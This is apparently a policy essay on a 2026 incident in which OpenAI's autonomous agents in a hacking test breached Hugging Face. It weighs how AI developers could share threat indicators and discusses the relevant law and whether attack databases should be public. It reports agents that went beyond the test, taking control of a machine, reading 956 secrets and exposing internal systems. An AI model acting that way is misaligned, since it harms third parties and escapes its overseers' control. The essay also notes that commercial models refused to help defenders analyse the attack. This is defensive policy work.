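| Shared field | Could OpenAI have recognised it on 17 July? |
|---|---|
| Artifactory hostname | Yes, by checking a list of its own servers |
| Organization 1 account | Perhaps, by searching its logs of outgoing traffic |
| Stolen credentials | Perhaps, by searching files the agents had left |
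| Technique numbers | No, because too many intrusions use the same techniques |

The hostname would have been the best field to share because OpenAI could have recognised it before finding anything wrong on its own side. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face found the hostname, so it may not have been available by 17 July.

An earlier match wouldn't have reduced Hugging Face's losses, since the agents' activity there had ended on 13 July, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in its test environment took control of a machine, read 956 stored secrets and created connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI could have prevented this if it had recognised the hostname on 17 July and stopped the tests.

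There were good reasons not to publish the hostname, though. Hugging Face couldn't have known whether the server's owner was responsible or another victim, and a private message to the owner would have been fairer and probably quicker. OpenAI later did something similar. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying service owners directly.

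Part of the problem was inside OpenAI. On 27 June, its responders traced suspicious network scans to agents in a hacking test and allowed the test to continue. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. If they had, they might have recognised their own tests in Hugging Face's description of an autonomous agent swarm.

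### Where developers could share in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators among the things members may share. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or show whether any stopped an intrusion.

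Hugging Face wasn't among those six companies, so the agreement would not have connected it with OpenAI. The Forum plans a trial with non-members, but intends to start with other frontier AI companies. Early on, it should also include companies that host models and datasets, because their systems hold things that attackers of AI developers want.

MITRE opened an AI incident-sharing channel alongside ATLAS in October 2024. Contributors can submit incident reports, which MITRE shares with participants in anonymised form. This works well for sharing lessons about techniques, but it would have been a poor way to link the July findings, because anonymising a report tends to remove hostnames and account names.

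The US government's efforts are more scattered. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. A year later, the day before Hugging Face's disclosure, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported plans for a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities. In November, a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Neither effort was aimed mainly at intrusions into AI developers.

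CISA, the agency that normally works with critical industries on cybersecurity, was missing from the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts worry the group could struggle without CISA. An August report urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) notes that this would give the industry access to federal services and tools. But *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that CISA has been issuing fewer alerts. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, attributes the decline to cuts in staff and money.

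### The US law that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the federal government or each other. According to Inside Privacy, it also exempts shared material from public-records requests and lets companies share without giving up legal privileges.

The Act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act by ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

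Sharing has continued in the meantime. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members already had contracts and habits for sharing, so their experience is a weak guide to what a young AI developer would do.

The Act's definitions may also need updating. Daniel thinks they could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. An indicator of a stolen credential fits the existing law well, but a finding that a model can help design a weapon, which Forum members may also share, is much harder to describe as a cyber threat indicator.

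### Why companies hold back

Competing developers that share information about a stolen checkpoint could also reveal how many chips a training run used or when the model will be ready, which might breach competition law. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. A fixed template like the five-object record above also helps, because it has no field for release dates. Developers should also decide separately how to respond to a warning, because telling competitors that a supplier has been compromised is much safer legally than agreeing with them to stop buying from it.

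Liability is a harder problem, because the Act protects a company from liability for sharing an indicator, but not for causing the intrusion. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. A company in OpenAI's position might be tempted to say nothing, so developers could agree in advance to notify anyone whose systems their agents enter.

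Developers have reason to keep incidents secret, because a report of a failed control reveals where the victim is weak. A trusted intermediary could reduce this exposure. Each developer would give the intermediary a list of its server names, and a victim would submit names from its logs. Nobody else would learn anything unless two entries matched. Such a service could have linked OpenAI to Hugging Face as soon as Hugging Face submitted the hostname. The intermediary would need strong security. Scrambling the names before submission would add little protection, because an intruder who stole the lists could scramble likely names and look for matches.

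Foreign members raise a similar worry, because their governments may be able to demand what they receive. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days. A foreign developer could also object to a US group whose members pass indicators to federal agencies. But a poisoned Python package threatens US and foreign developers alike, so excluding foreign companies from every exchange would leave some without warnings they need. A sensible compromise is to use separate TAXII collections, with reports of malicious packages open to all members and information from investigations of state attackers limited to a few.

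Free riding is another problem. Suppose six developers belong to a group, and writing up an incident takes the victim 10 hours but saves each of the other five 4 hours. If each company writes one report, each spends 10 hours and saves 20, but a company that writes none still saves 20.

A group can make access depend on contributions, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. A simple quota would encourage members to submit old addresses in bulk, so the group should give more credit for records that others confirm or use. A small developer with few incidents could contribute by testing other members' detections.

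### Whether attack databases should be public

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, recommended in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that owners of attack databases consider limiting public access. A database of working attacks saves attackers the trouble of finding them. The case for limits is probably stronger now, because an AI agent can read an entire database and try each attack in turn.

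Restricted access would also exclude many defenders, including independent researchers who could correct mistakes in the entries. After Hugging Face published its account, Elastic could use it without permission from either company to explain how customers could detect similar attacks. A closed database is also an attractive target for attackers.

OpenAI's technical report shows what publication can add. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details from the company. The report later revealed that a hostname, an account and two credentials had linked the investigations, so other developers now know which fields to exchange. In OpenAI's statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for solving AI safety "in the open". His company had a particular reason to care about defenders' access to models, because commercial models had refused to help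 it analyse the attack.

The two positions conflict less if a database has more than one level of access. As with a developer's own findings, general descriptions can be public while working exploit code and successful injection prompts go only to vetted testers. The database owner should also set a date for reviewing whether each entry still needs protection, and give outsiders a quick way to apply for access.
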